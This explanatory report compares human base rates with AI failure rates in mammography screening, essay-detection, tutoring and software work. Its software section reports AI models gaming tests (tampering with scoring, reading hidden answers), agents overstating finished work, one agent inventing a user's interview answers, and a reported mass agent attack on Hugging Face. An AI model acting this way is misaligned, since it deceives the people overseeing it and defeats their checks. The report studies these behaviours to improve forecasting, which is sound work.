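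The results contradict the pessimistic forecast (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, The Lancet). Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, according to the trial's abstract as reproduced by Institut national du cancer (2026). This means that screening correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer in each group, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

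The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a rate 12 percent lower with AI. That is about 82 cancers against 93. With counts this small, chance alone would often produce a difference of 11, and the result was not statistically significant. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning any increase in interval cancers was smaller than a limit set in advance.

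The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. Those 80 or so extra detections came with only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to show how much the women benefited.

Random assignment made the two groups alike apart from the method of screening. Following the women afterwards revealed cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. The trial also measured the AI and the radiologists working together, so nobody had to guess how much weight the radiologists would give the AI's predictions. A chest X-ray clinic, or a screening programme with a different AI system, would still need its own results.

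## Teaching: detectors, tutors and unfamiliar mistakes

Teachers know which mistakes students tend to make and how far to trust a colleague who says a student has cheated. AI detectors now estimate whether a language model wrote a text, and AI tutors and graders explain and mark schoolwork. Teachers' experience with students and colleagues may not apply to these systems.

### What an accusation is worth

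A teacher who wrongly accuses a student may face a complaint and will probably feel bad about it. Most teachers therefore want good evidence before they accuse anyone, and their colleagues can assume that an accusation is based on some evidence. Neither penalties nor guilt restrain a detector when it flags an essay.

The detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold, which is the only limit on what it flags. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (human-written texts flagged as AI) but lets more AI text through. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) recommends first choosing the highest acceptable false positive rate, such as 0.5 percent, and then setting the threshold to match.

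A flag is also hard to check. Plagiarism software can show the passage a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what a score of "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text resembling AI writing.

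Some instructors have treated a detector's score as enough evidence of AI use. According to a memo from Washington State University (2026), a third of the university's hearing board cases about AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The instructors may have trusted the detector as they would a colleague, or they may have had nothing else to submit. The findings don't show that the students were innocent.

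### How many flagged essays are honest

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. A detector catches 90 percent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 AI essays and 9 student-written ones, so 1 in 11 flagged essays is student-written.

Now suppose the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of the honest essays from one group of writers. If that group hands in 100 essays, 10 of them written by AI, the detector flags 9 AI essays and 18 honest ones, so two-thirds of the 27 flagged essays are honest.

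The result also depends on how common cheating is:

| Essays | Written by AI | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 20% | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 1 | 1% |

In the third row, so few students cheated that half of the flagged essays are honest, even though the detector flags only 1 percent of honest essays. A teacher in that class who read "1 percent false positives" as 99 percent certainty that a flagged student cheated would be seriously mistaken.

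### The 2023 findings on non-native writers

The 20 percent in the example is low by the standards of early detectors. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of them, compared with 5 percent of essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

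Liang and colleagues traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a limited English vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices more like a native speaker's, the false positive rate fell to 12 percent. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5 to 57 percent.

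Teachers often become suspicious when an essay seems too good for the student who handed it in. These detectors reacted to plain wording, so they could flag students a teacher would not have suspected.

The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports Turnitin's reply that its own detector, which many universities use, had a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words.

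### What current detectors get wrong

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated far less often. Four teams have tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on writing from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and novels. Epoch AI, a research organization, used 495 passages by 99 established authors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 academic abstracts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used application essays for an American master's programme in public policy.

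| Test | Pangram false positives | GPTZero false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0–0.8%, depending on genre | 0–2.4%, depending on genre |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | 0–0.1%, depending on year | 0.1–0.3%, depending on year |

Isley and colleagues also found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores. A teacher who still expects these two detectors to flag most non-native writers is much too pessimistic. Requarth, a critic of the industry, consulted independent computer scientists and now accepts in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by AI, but still expects more errors in real use than companies report.

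None of the four tests used ordinary coursework, and none included Turnitin. Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's threshold to suit their own collection of texts, which makes the results look better than they otherwise would.

The more essays a student hands in, the higher the chance that at least one is falsely flagged. In 2022, GPTZero flagged 0.3 percent of the admissions essays, but 1.4 percent of applicants had at least one flagged essay, because each had submitted several. At the same rate, a student who wrote 40 honest essays over a degree would have an 11 percent chance of at least one false flag, if errors were independent.

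Those figures count only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence. Pangram also has a "mixed" label for texts it judges to be part human and part AI. If a university treated that label as an accusation, as well as the "AI" label, the share of 2022 applicants with at least one essay flagged by Pangram would rise from 0.5 percent to 11.9 percent.

Other detectors are much worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on more than 100,000 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT's release. The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0.0 to 100 percent. When a human editor had polished a document, some detectors became more likely to flag it and others less. A general chatbot may not be a safe substitute either. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model that Karr and colleagues used for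 comparison, wrongly flagged 47 percent of the abstracts from before ChatGPT.

### When AI has only edited the text

Even an accurate detector may not show whether a student broke the rules, because many courses let students use AI to correct or polish their own writing. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited older abstracts and 80 percent of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. The researchers asked Gemini for a rewrite that went beyond grammar, so some teachers would have objected to it too.

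Lighter AI edits can also cause detectors to flag a text. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43 percent of human texts and GPTZero flagged 65 percent after an older Llama model made "extremely minor" changes to them. Both companies have since updated their detectors.

Whether such flags are errors depends on the course's rules. If the rules ban all AI assistance, the flag is correct, but if they allow AI editing, the detector has flagged a student who obeyed them. A colleague could read the student's drafts to tell whose ideas they were, which a detector can't do from the final wording alone.

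### What universities have done

Washington State cancelled its Turnitin detector in February 2026. The university reasoned in a memo that even a 1 percent false positive rate would have meant about 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 assessments Turnitin analysed in autumn 2024. The 1 percent was an assumption, and the university applied it to all the work, including any that AI had written. If AI wrote a tenth of the assessments, there would have been about 1,340 wrong flags. A post on the faculty senate's forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, objected that the change came mid-semester without warning, when instructors were already struggling with unauthorized AI use.

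In Australia, Curtin University announced in *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that it would switch off the detector in January 2026. The University of New England followed in February. It now allows unrestricted AI use in learning tasks and verifies students' ability in assessments held under controlled conditions, so it no longer needs a detector. The University of Melbourne keeps the software but forbids staff from making an allegation on its result alone (*Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*). Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026) reports that some South African universities have also dropped detectors and that one never adopted them.

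Courts may also reject a detector's score as proof. The law firm Steptoe describes *Newby v. Adelphi University*, in which a professor accused a student after Turnitin gave an essay a score of 100 percent. The student lost an internal appeal, then successfully sued the university.

### Whether teachers can tell

A university that drops its detector may rely more on teachers to notice AI writing. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, tested 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers on a mix of student essays and ChatGPT texts. Neither group could identify the ChatGPT texts, and both were overconfident, though there were some signs that experience helped.

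Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023) gave 69 high school teachers an easier task. Each pair of essays contained one by a student and one by ChatGPT, so guessing would have been right half the time. The teachers were right 70 percent of the time, and more confident teachers did no better. Well-written student essays were especially hard to tell apart from ChatGPT's. Heyman said in UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* that the team had not expected English teachers, or teachers who had used ChatGPT, to find the task so difficult.

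Real marking can be harder still, because nobody tells the marker that one of two essays is fake. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly entered AI-written answers in undergraduate psychology exams at the University of Reading. According to Scimex's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*, they submitted the answers under 33 invented students, and 94 percent went undetected. The AI-written answers scored half a grade boundary higher on average than real students' answers, according to the study's finding as quoted in mguhlin's *AI Detection* (2025).

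Some markers may have had suspicions and kept quiet. The harm a false accusation can do makes teachers' accusations more reliable but also rarer.

All three studies measured how well people detect AI writing. Their results help estimate the escape rate, the share of AI-written work that gets past a teacher, but not how often an AI system makes mistakes. The Reading exam answers escaped notice even though they were better than most students' work, so a high escape rate doesn't mean the AI performed badly.

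Suspicion can also harm students without a formal accusation. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays and say which ones they thought AI had written. GPTZero classified about a third of the essays they attributed to AI as human-written. The officers tended to rate suspected essays lower, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for GPTZero's classification.

### Tutors, graders and the mistakes students make

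A teacher who checks an AI tutor's answers will naturally look for the mistakes that students make. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested whether language models make the same mistakes. The study used 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, and records of how many students chose each option.

When a model got a question wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49 and 59 percent of the time, depending on the model. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33 percent. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the rate fell to between 39 and 44 percent.

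Students don't all make the same mistake. In an example from the paper, 30 percent of students choose one wrong answer, 20 percent another and 15 percent the third. A student who gets that question wrong picks the most common wrong answer 46 percent of the time (30/65). So a model that picks the most common wrong answer half the times it errs might be as typical as a real student.

Multiple-choice questions probably make models look more like students than they are, though. Well-written wrong options reflect common misconceptions, and a model that answers incorrectly has to pick one of them. A tutor that writes its own explanations can make a mistake that no student has made. Even with only three wrong options, the largest model chose the one least popular with students in 16 percent of its errors. These models are also from 2024, so their error patterns may not match those of current tutors.

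AI graders raise a similar problem. Isley and colleagues had an AI model score essays on seven qualities, including grammar and originality, and weighted the scores to match admissions officers' ratings as closely as possible. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with those ratings. That is fairly close agreement, but it doesn't show whether the remaining differences resemble those between two human markers. Some may not be the AI's errors, since the officers marked down essays they suspected were AI-written.

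Even if models and students gave similar wrong answers, they could still struggle with different questions. In the school mathematics experiments, ChatGPT's failures had no correlation with how hard people found the problems. Suppose an AI tutor answers 800 questions that students find easy and 200 that they find hard, and gets 5 percent of each wrong. It makes 40 mistakes on the easy questions and 10 on the hard ones. A teacher who checks only the hard questions will miss at least 80 percent of the mistakes.

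That teacher may also draw the wrong conclusion. A student who got only 5 percent of the hard questions wrong would make almost no mistakes on the easy ones, so the teacher might decide that the tutor's easy answers are safe. But if the tutor's failures followed the students' pattern, with 34 mistakes on hard questions and 16 on easy ones, the same check could find 34 of the 50. A teacher who doesn't know which pattern a tutor follows can check 100 questions of each kind. If the tutor gets 5 percent of each kind wrong, there would be about five mistakes in each sample. If it follows the students' pattern, there would be about 17 among the hard questions and two among the easy ones.

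## Software: forecasts of speed and of cheating on tests

Few lawyers, doctors or teachers wrote down in advance how they expected AI systems to perform. Forecasts about software are better documented. For a randomized trial in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected forecasts about speed from developers and outside experts, then measured what happened. Programmers wrote down much less about whether they expected AI systems to cheat on tests.

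### Every group expected AI to save time

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When allowed to use AI, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks in total.

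The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, and offered them $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction of the result. All three groups expected AI to save time, but it made the work slower:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
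| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers judged their own work much better than they judged AI's effect on it. The correlation between forecast and actual task times was about 0.6, both with AI and without. Years of feedback had taught them to tell long tasks from short ones, but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Using the tools did not correct this mistake, perhaps because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

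The outside experts may have based their forecasts on earlier studies of AI assistance rather than on people's usual performance. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which AI sped up programmers by 21 and 56 percent, and a forecast of 38 or 39 percent falls between the two. If so, the experts started from a base rate for programmers using AI, but those programmers had worked on artificial tasks, such as building a basic web server. The developers in the trial worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged over a million lines of code.

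The trial measured productivity, which only partly reflects how often AI fails, so its 19 percent slowdown can't be converted into a failure rate. Failures did take up some of the developers' time. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. But they also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, which could slow down someone who already knew what to type even if the AI never made a mistake. An unreliable system could also save time overall if its mistakes were easy to spot.

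### Why the second trial was harder to run

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. By February 2026 it had concluded that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

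Holding back tasks that AI speeds up makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20 percent of the developer's time. If the developer withholds 20 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5 percent.

The estimates moved towards a speedup. Developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero. Largely because of what participants said, METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it regards the data as very weak evidence of how much more.

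The developers' original forecast of a 24 percent time saving lies inside the interval for the returning group. The forecast was wrong for the tools they were using then, but the same forecast made a year later might have been about right.

### What a passing test suite takes for granted

Programmers check code with tests, small programs that run the code and compare its results with the correct ones. When a colleague's change passes every test, a reviewer usually takes this as good evidence that the change works. That is reasonable only if the colleague did not alter the tests so that the code would pass, or write code that gives correct answers only on the tests, and few colleagues would do either. In AI research, scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Training can encourage it, just as it can encourage guessing.

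Written forecasts of reward hacking are hard to find. OpenAI predicted one narrow trick by its own models, "calculator hacking", but METR asked the developers in its trial only about time. We have to use the checks that most programmers built to infer what they expected.

One such check is SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that asks AI agents to fix bugs that real projects have already fixed. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users caught agents searching a project's stored history for information about later versions of the code. The designers had left the answers where agents could find them. They may have assumed that nobody would look, or not realized the answers were there, so this is only weak evidence of what they believed about AI.

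People do not always follow the rules either. In 3 of 54 screen recordings (about 6 percent) from METR's 2025 trial, developers used AI on tasks where they had agreed not to, even though they were recording themselves. This is less serious than faking a test result, but a programmer who assumes that colleagues never cut corners is wrong about the human base rate as well.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that 391 Java projects had accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of modifying existing tests were 24 to 30 percent lower when an AI agent had taken part, and the odds of deleting tests were 23 to 49 percent lower. Agents' pull requests also added new tests more often. If agents routinely tampered with tests, they might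 be expected to change or delete existing ones more often than people do.

This is reassuring about the code that projects accept, though reviewers may have rejected the worst attempts. Most changes to tests are also legitimate, because a program's tests have to change when its intended behaviour does. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents did worst on tests that still passed but did not check the program's new behaviour. A reviewer looking for altered tests would miss this problem because those tests are unchanged.

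### How much cheating rates vary

METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, a document about its testing, that METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1 percent of attempts. The Decoder reported 1 to 2 percent. But on one task, making a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. That task comes from *RE-Bench*, a set of AI research tasks. In an independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated every time on another task from the set, though the replication used only ten runs and an AI judge decided which ones were cheating.

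NIST's rates are mostly lower. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described how the center had searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. They counted only runs in which the model succeeded by cheating, not failed attempts, and they treat their rates as lower bounds. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how it was built, even if no rule forbids this, so the term can cover behavior that a person might see as initiative.

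Averaging over models also hid differences between them. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, NIST found four solutions that came from searching the internet. GPT-5 produced three of them and o3 one, while nine other models produced none.

The UK's AI Security Institute counted attempts to cheat as well as successes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested on the institute's security tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 67 of 475 runs.

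*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and found that five of seven models took them more than half the time. In one family of tasks, where the data contained nothing useful to learn, the rate was only 16.3 percent. Agents often read the hidden answers there too, but the judges counted this as cheating only if the final solution used them. A stricter definition would have produced a higher rate from the same runs.

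Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects some of the highest figures for cheating. One comes from the code editor company Cursor, which had an AI auditor examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software problems. A second comes from METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, where the model tried to get the grading material.

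| Tasks | Models | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Hamin and Edelman) | several | runs solved by disabling the tests' checks | at least 0.2% |
| METR's task suite (OpenAI) | o3 | attempts with detected cheating | about 1% |
| CVE-Bench, on security flaws (Hamin and Edelman) | several | runs solved by crashing the target instead of using the flaw | at least 4.8% |
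| Security tasks (AISI) | five | runs with attempted cheating | 7.8–14.1% |
| Speeding up code (OpenAI) | o3 | runs that tampered with the scoring | 21% |
| *BAITBENCH* | seven | final solutions that rely on cheating | 20.8–76.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro (Rogero) | Claude Opus 4.8 | successful runs that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
| Early MirrorCode (Rogero) | Claude Opus 4.6 | attempts with cheating | about 80% |

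These numbers should not be averaged because they come from different models and cover different acts, and some are shares of all runs while others are shares of successes. Even the results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are hard to compare. Hamin and Edelman found that models looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1 percent of runs on Verified, while Cursor's auditor attributed 63 percent of successes on Pro to known solutions. Cursor tested a much newer model and counted only successful runs.

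The o3 results show that the same model can cheat at different rates on different tasks. Suppose a model tampers with the scoring in 20 percent of attempts when it can reach the scoring code, and never cheats otherwise. If it can reach that code in 5 percent of an evaluation's tasks, it will cheat in 1 percent of attempts overall. If it can reach the code in half of a company's tasks, it will cheat in 10 percent of attempts there. The evaluation's 1 percent would be correct for its own mix of tasks but too low for the company's.

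A clear instruction not to cheat is less reliable with a model than programmers might expect from working with colleagues. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which a model cheated on a task in 80 percent of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent. Asking the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised it to 95 percent, and saying that the work would help Alzheimer's research lowered it to 70. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions about valid methods lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points. In the replication with o3, an instruction tied more closely to the situation reduced cheating from ten runs in ten to three in ten. Instructions can help, but someone has to test the exact wording on the task in question.

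All of these rates measure each run separately, as if every agent worked alone. According to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 agents had taken part. Rates like these can therefore badly understate what many copies will do together.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

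Rogero calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. An experienced programmer might expect them to cheat less, because a skilled colleague has less need to cheat, while a pessimist might expect them to cheat more, because they can find more loopholes. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models coding tasks that they cannot pass honestly, also found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which uses long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheated less. AISI found no clear trend, and suspects that how each model was trained matters as well as its ability.

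Both expectations can be partly right. Suppose an older model can't solve 40 of 100 tasks and cheats on a quarter of those, or 10 tasks. Its successor is stuck on only 10 but cheats on half of them, or 5 tasks. The overall rate of cheating has halved, although the new model is twice as likely to cheat when it is stuck. On harder work, its overall rate could rise above the old model's. Rogero cites supporting evidence from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which some models that did not cheat on standard tasks did so on harder versions.

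Rogero is more confident that the cheating is becoming more sophisticated, which would make it harder to detect. A falling rate could mean either that models cheat less or that evaluators catch less of the cheating.

Cheating can also ruin measurements of ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication, so METR had little freedom to exaggerate. METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR did not consider any of these figures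 reliable, so a programmer could not use the test to learn how often Sol would try a long task without cheating and fail.

Sol's record is also not a reliable guide to other models. Two Claude models never cheated on the impossible coding tasks described earlier, and the newest models reportedly cheat much less.

### Work reported as finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization, describes AI agents that stopped early, skipped the trickier parts of a task and reported that they had finished. The agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often gave long lists of completed work and said little about what was missing. Greenblatt therefore could not trust their reports the way most programmers trust a colleague who says a job is done. Programmers believe colleagues because anyone who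 often made that claim falsely would soon lose everyone's trust.

Having a second AI review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed the reports too. Runs in which an AI cheated could look better to a reviewer than honest runs that achieved more. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it.

Greenblatt writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest". He adds that traits found together in people may not occur together in AI systems. For example, he had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, and when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not.

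That question is easy to ask, but it may not work as well for cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably acknowledge the attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention the cheating in the reasoning they wrote while working.

Many people at AI companies disagree with Greenblatt and think current systems are well aligned, meaning that they genuinely try to do what they should. He also points out that his experience is unusual because he often gives agents very difficult tasks that are hard to check and lets them run for a long time without supervision. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software.

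Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, followed up his account by measuring how often such behaviour occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, using one AI model to judge them and another to challenge the first model's most serious findings. In the public dataset that supplied many of these, agents severely oversold their work in 1.8 percent of sessions and severely weakened a check on it without permission in 1.9 percent. These figures count only behaviour that was blatant or had serious consequences.

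In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product's design. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 questions returned empty answers. The agent made up the user's answers, saved them as decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from. A programmer checking a colleague's meeting notes might look for a misunderstanding, but would hardly think to check whether anyone had answered the questions.

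The figure of about 2 percent is much lower than Greenblatt's account might suggest, but the two are compatible because most people's sessions differ from his. The figures are also an imperfect base rate. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had given the agents unusually explicit review rules to break. Agents can evade a review only if someone has asked for it, so a team that introduces strict checks may see more evasion even if the agent hasn't changed. The researchers also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, and chose not to measure laziness, one of Greenblatt's main complaints.

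Greenblatt also published dated probabilities about an AI system's conduct, which few people in any of the four professions have done. He estimated that within a year, by April 2027, the problems he described had about a 70 percent chance of being greatly reduced, or at least no longer being among the main obstacles to using the systems, and about a 45 percent chance of being almost completely gone. Both predictions refer to work as difficult for future models, and as hard to check, as his was for the models of early 2026. Without that condition, newer models could appear to have improved only because the old tasks had become easy for them.

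## Choosing a reference class and correcting the estimate

Anyone can check Greenblatt's forecasts, because he gave a date, a probability and the kind of work they cover. A firm can build a similar forecast for its own AI system by splitting the question into parts, comparing the groups that could supply a base rate, deciding how much weight to give the human record, and then having experts write down their estimates before anyone tests the system.

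### Step 1: Split the forecast into parts

A lawyer who has to say how many invented citations will reach a judge is guessing several things at once. Separating them lets the lawyer answer the parts that legal experience covers:

undetected failures = exposure × failure rate × escape rate

Exposure is how many times the system could fail, and in what situations. The failure rate is the share of its outputs that contain a given kind of failure, and the escape rate is the share of those failures that get past the checks.

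Suppose a firm files 5,000 citations a month and is thinking of having an AI system draft them. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Lawyers draft | AI system drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Citations a month | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share invented | 0.02% | 2% |
| Invented citations a month | 1 | 100 |
| Share of these that checks miss | 10% | 50% |
| Undetected inventions a month | 0.1 | 50 |

The total rises 500-fold because the failure rate rises by a factor of 100 and the escape rate by a factor of 5. A forecaster who corrected the failure rate but kept the old 10 percent escape rate would expect 10 undetected inventions a month instead of 50. In this example, the checks work less well on the AI system's drafts because the checkers learned their job on human drafts. They look for misspelled names and wrong page numbers, which an invented case may not have.

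A senior lawyer can estimate exposure well by counting the citations in past briefs, and also knows a lot about severity, the harm done by one undetected failure. But estimating the failure rate and the escape rate requires evidence about AI. This is easy to overlook for the escape rate, because the lawyer knows how often the firm's checks catch mistakes made by people. Exposure can also change after the firm starts using the system. If drafting takes less work, lawyers may file longer briefs or take on cases they used to turn away.

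Severity needs its own estimate, because "the risk is low" can mean that a failure is rare or that it does little harm. If an undetected invention costs the firm $2,000 on average, the lawyers' inventions cost $200 a month and the AI system's cost $100,000 a month. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risks in much the same way, into how often a harmful chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much damage follows. AI can change any of these without changing the others, and separate estimates make it easier to find the source of a disagreement.

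Multiplying averages can give too low an estimate if the system fails most often where the checks are weakest. Suppose half of the 5,000 citations are to famous cases, where the system invents 1 percent and the checks miss 20 percent of the inventions. The other half are to obscure cases, where the figures are 3 and 80 percent. The averages are still 2 and 50 percent, which suggests 50 undetected inventions, but the true total is 5 + 60 = 65. Murray, Quarks and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by asking experts how likely each step of a cyberattack was to succeed if the previous step had succeeded (*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, 2025). A law firm should likewise ask what share of the AI system's own inventions the firm's checks would miss, and ask separately for famous and obscure cases.

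The formula also covers only the failures that somebody has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) points out that conventional risk assessment relies on well-understood ways of failing, while advanced AI systems can exploit weaknesses and behave in unexpected ways. When an agent makes up a user's answers and reports them as real, the failure itself weakens the check on the agent's work. In such cases, nobody can estimate the escape rate from how well the checks catch honest mistakes.

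### Step 2: Compare reference classes

No rule says which reference class is right for a brief drafted by an AI system, but a forecaster can list the candidates and ask how each might mislead:

| Reference class | What favours it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals at the same task | Long records, the same kind of work and the same definition of a failure | Penalties and moral cost hold some failures down, and no professional writes by predicting text |
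| People under weaker sanctions, such as students | Shows what people do when they have less to lose | Students still have a conscience, and their lack of skill adds honest mistakes |
| The previous model in the same deployment | Same users, tasks and checks, and a similar way of producing text | A newer model can be worse at one thing, and users may give it harder work |
| The same model on similar tasks | Evidence about the system itself, often from many tests | A small change in the task can change the rate greatly |
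| Other automated systems, such as legal databases | No fatigue, fear or shame, and often a long record | The system may be unable to fail in the way that matters |

The table's warnings about models are based on two cases described earlier. False citations rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and o3 cheated at a much higher rate on one task than across METR's tests as a whole. Even so, the previous model in the same deployment is often the best starting point if the firm kept a record of that model's failures.

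Medical statisticians have spent decades on the similar question of when results from one group of patients apply to another. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 papers on it. International guidelines require researchers to show that the two groups are alike in the factors that affect the disease and the response to treatment. The groups must also overlap. In a trial of adults aged 18 to 80, results for the youngest may tell us something about 17-year-olds, but no participant resembles a baby.

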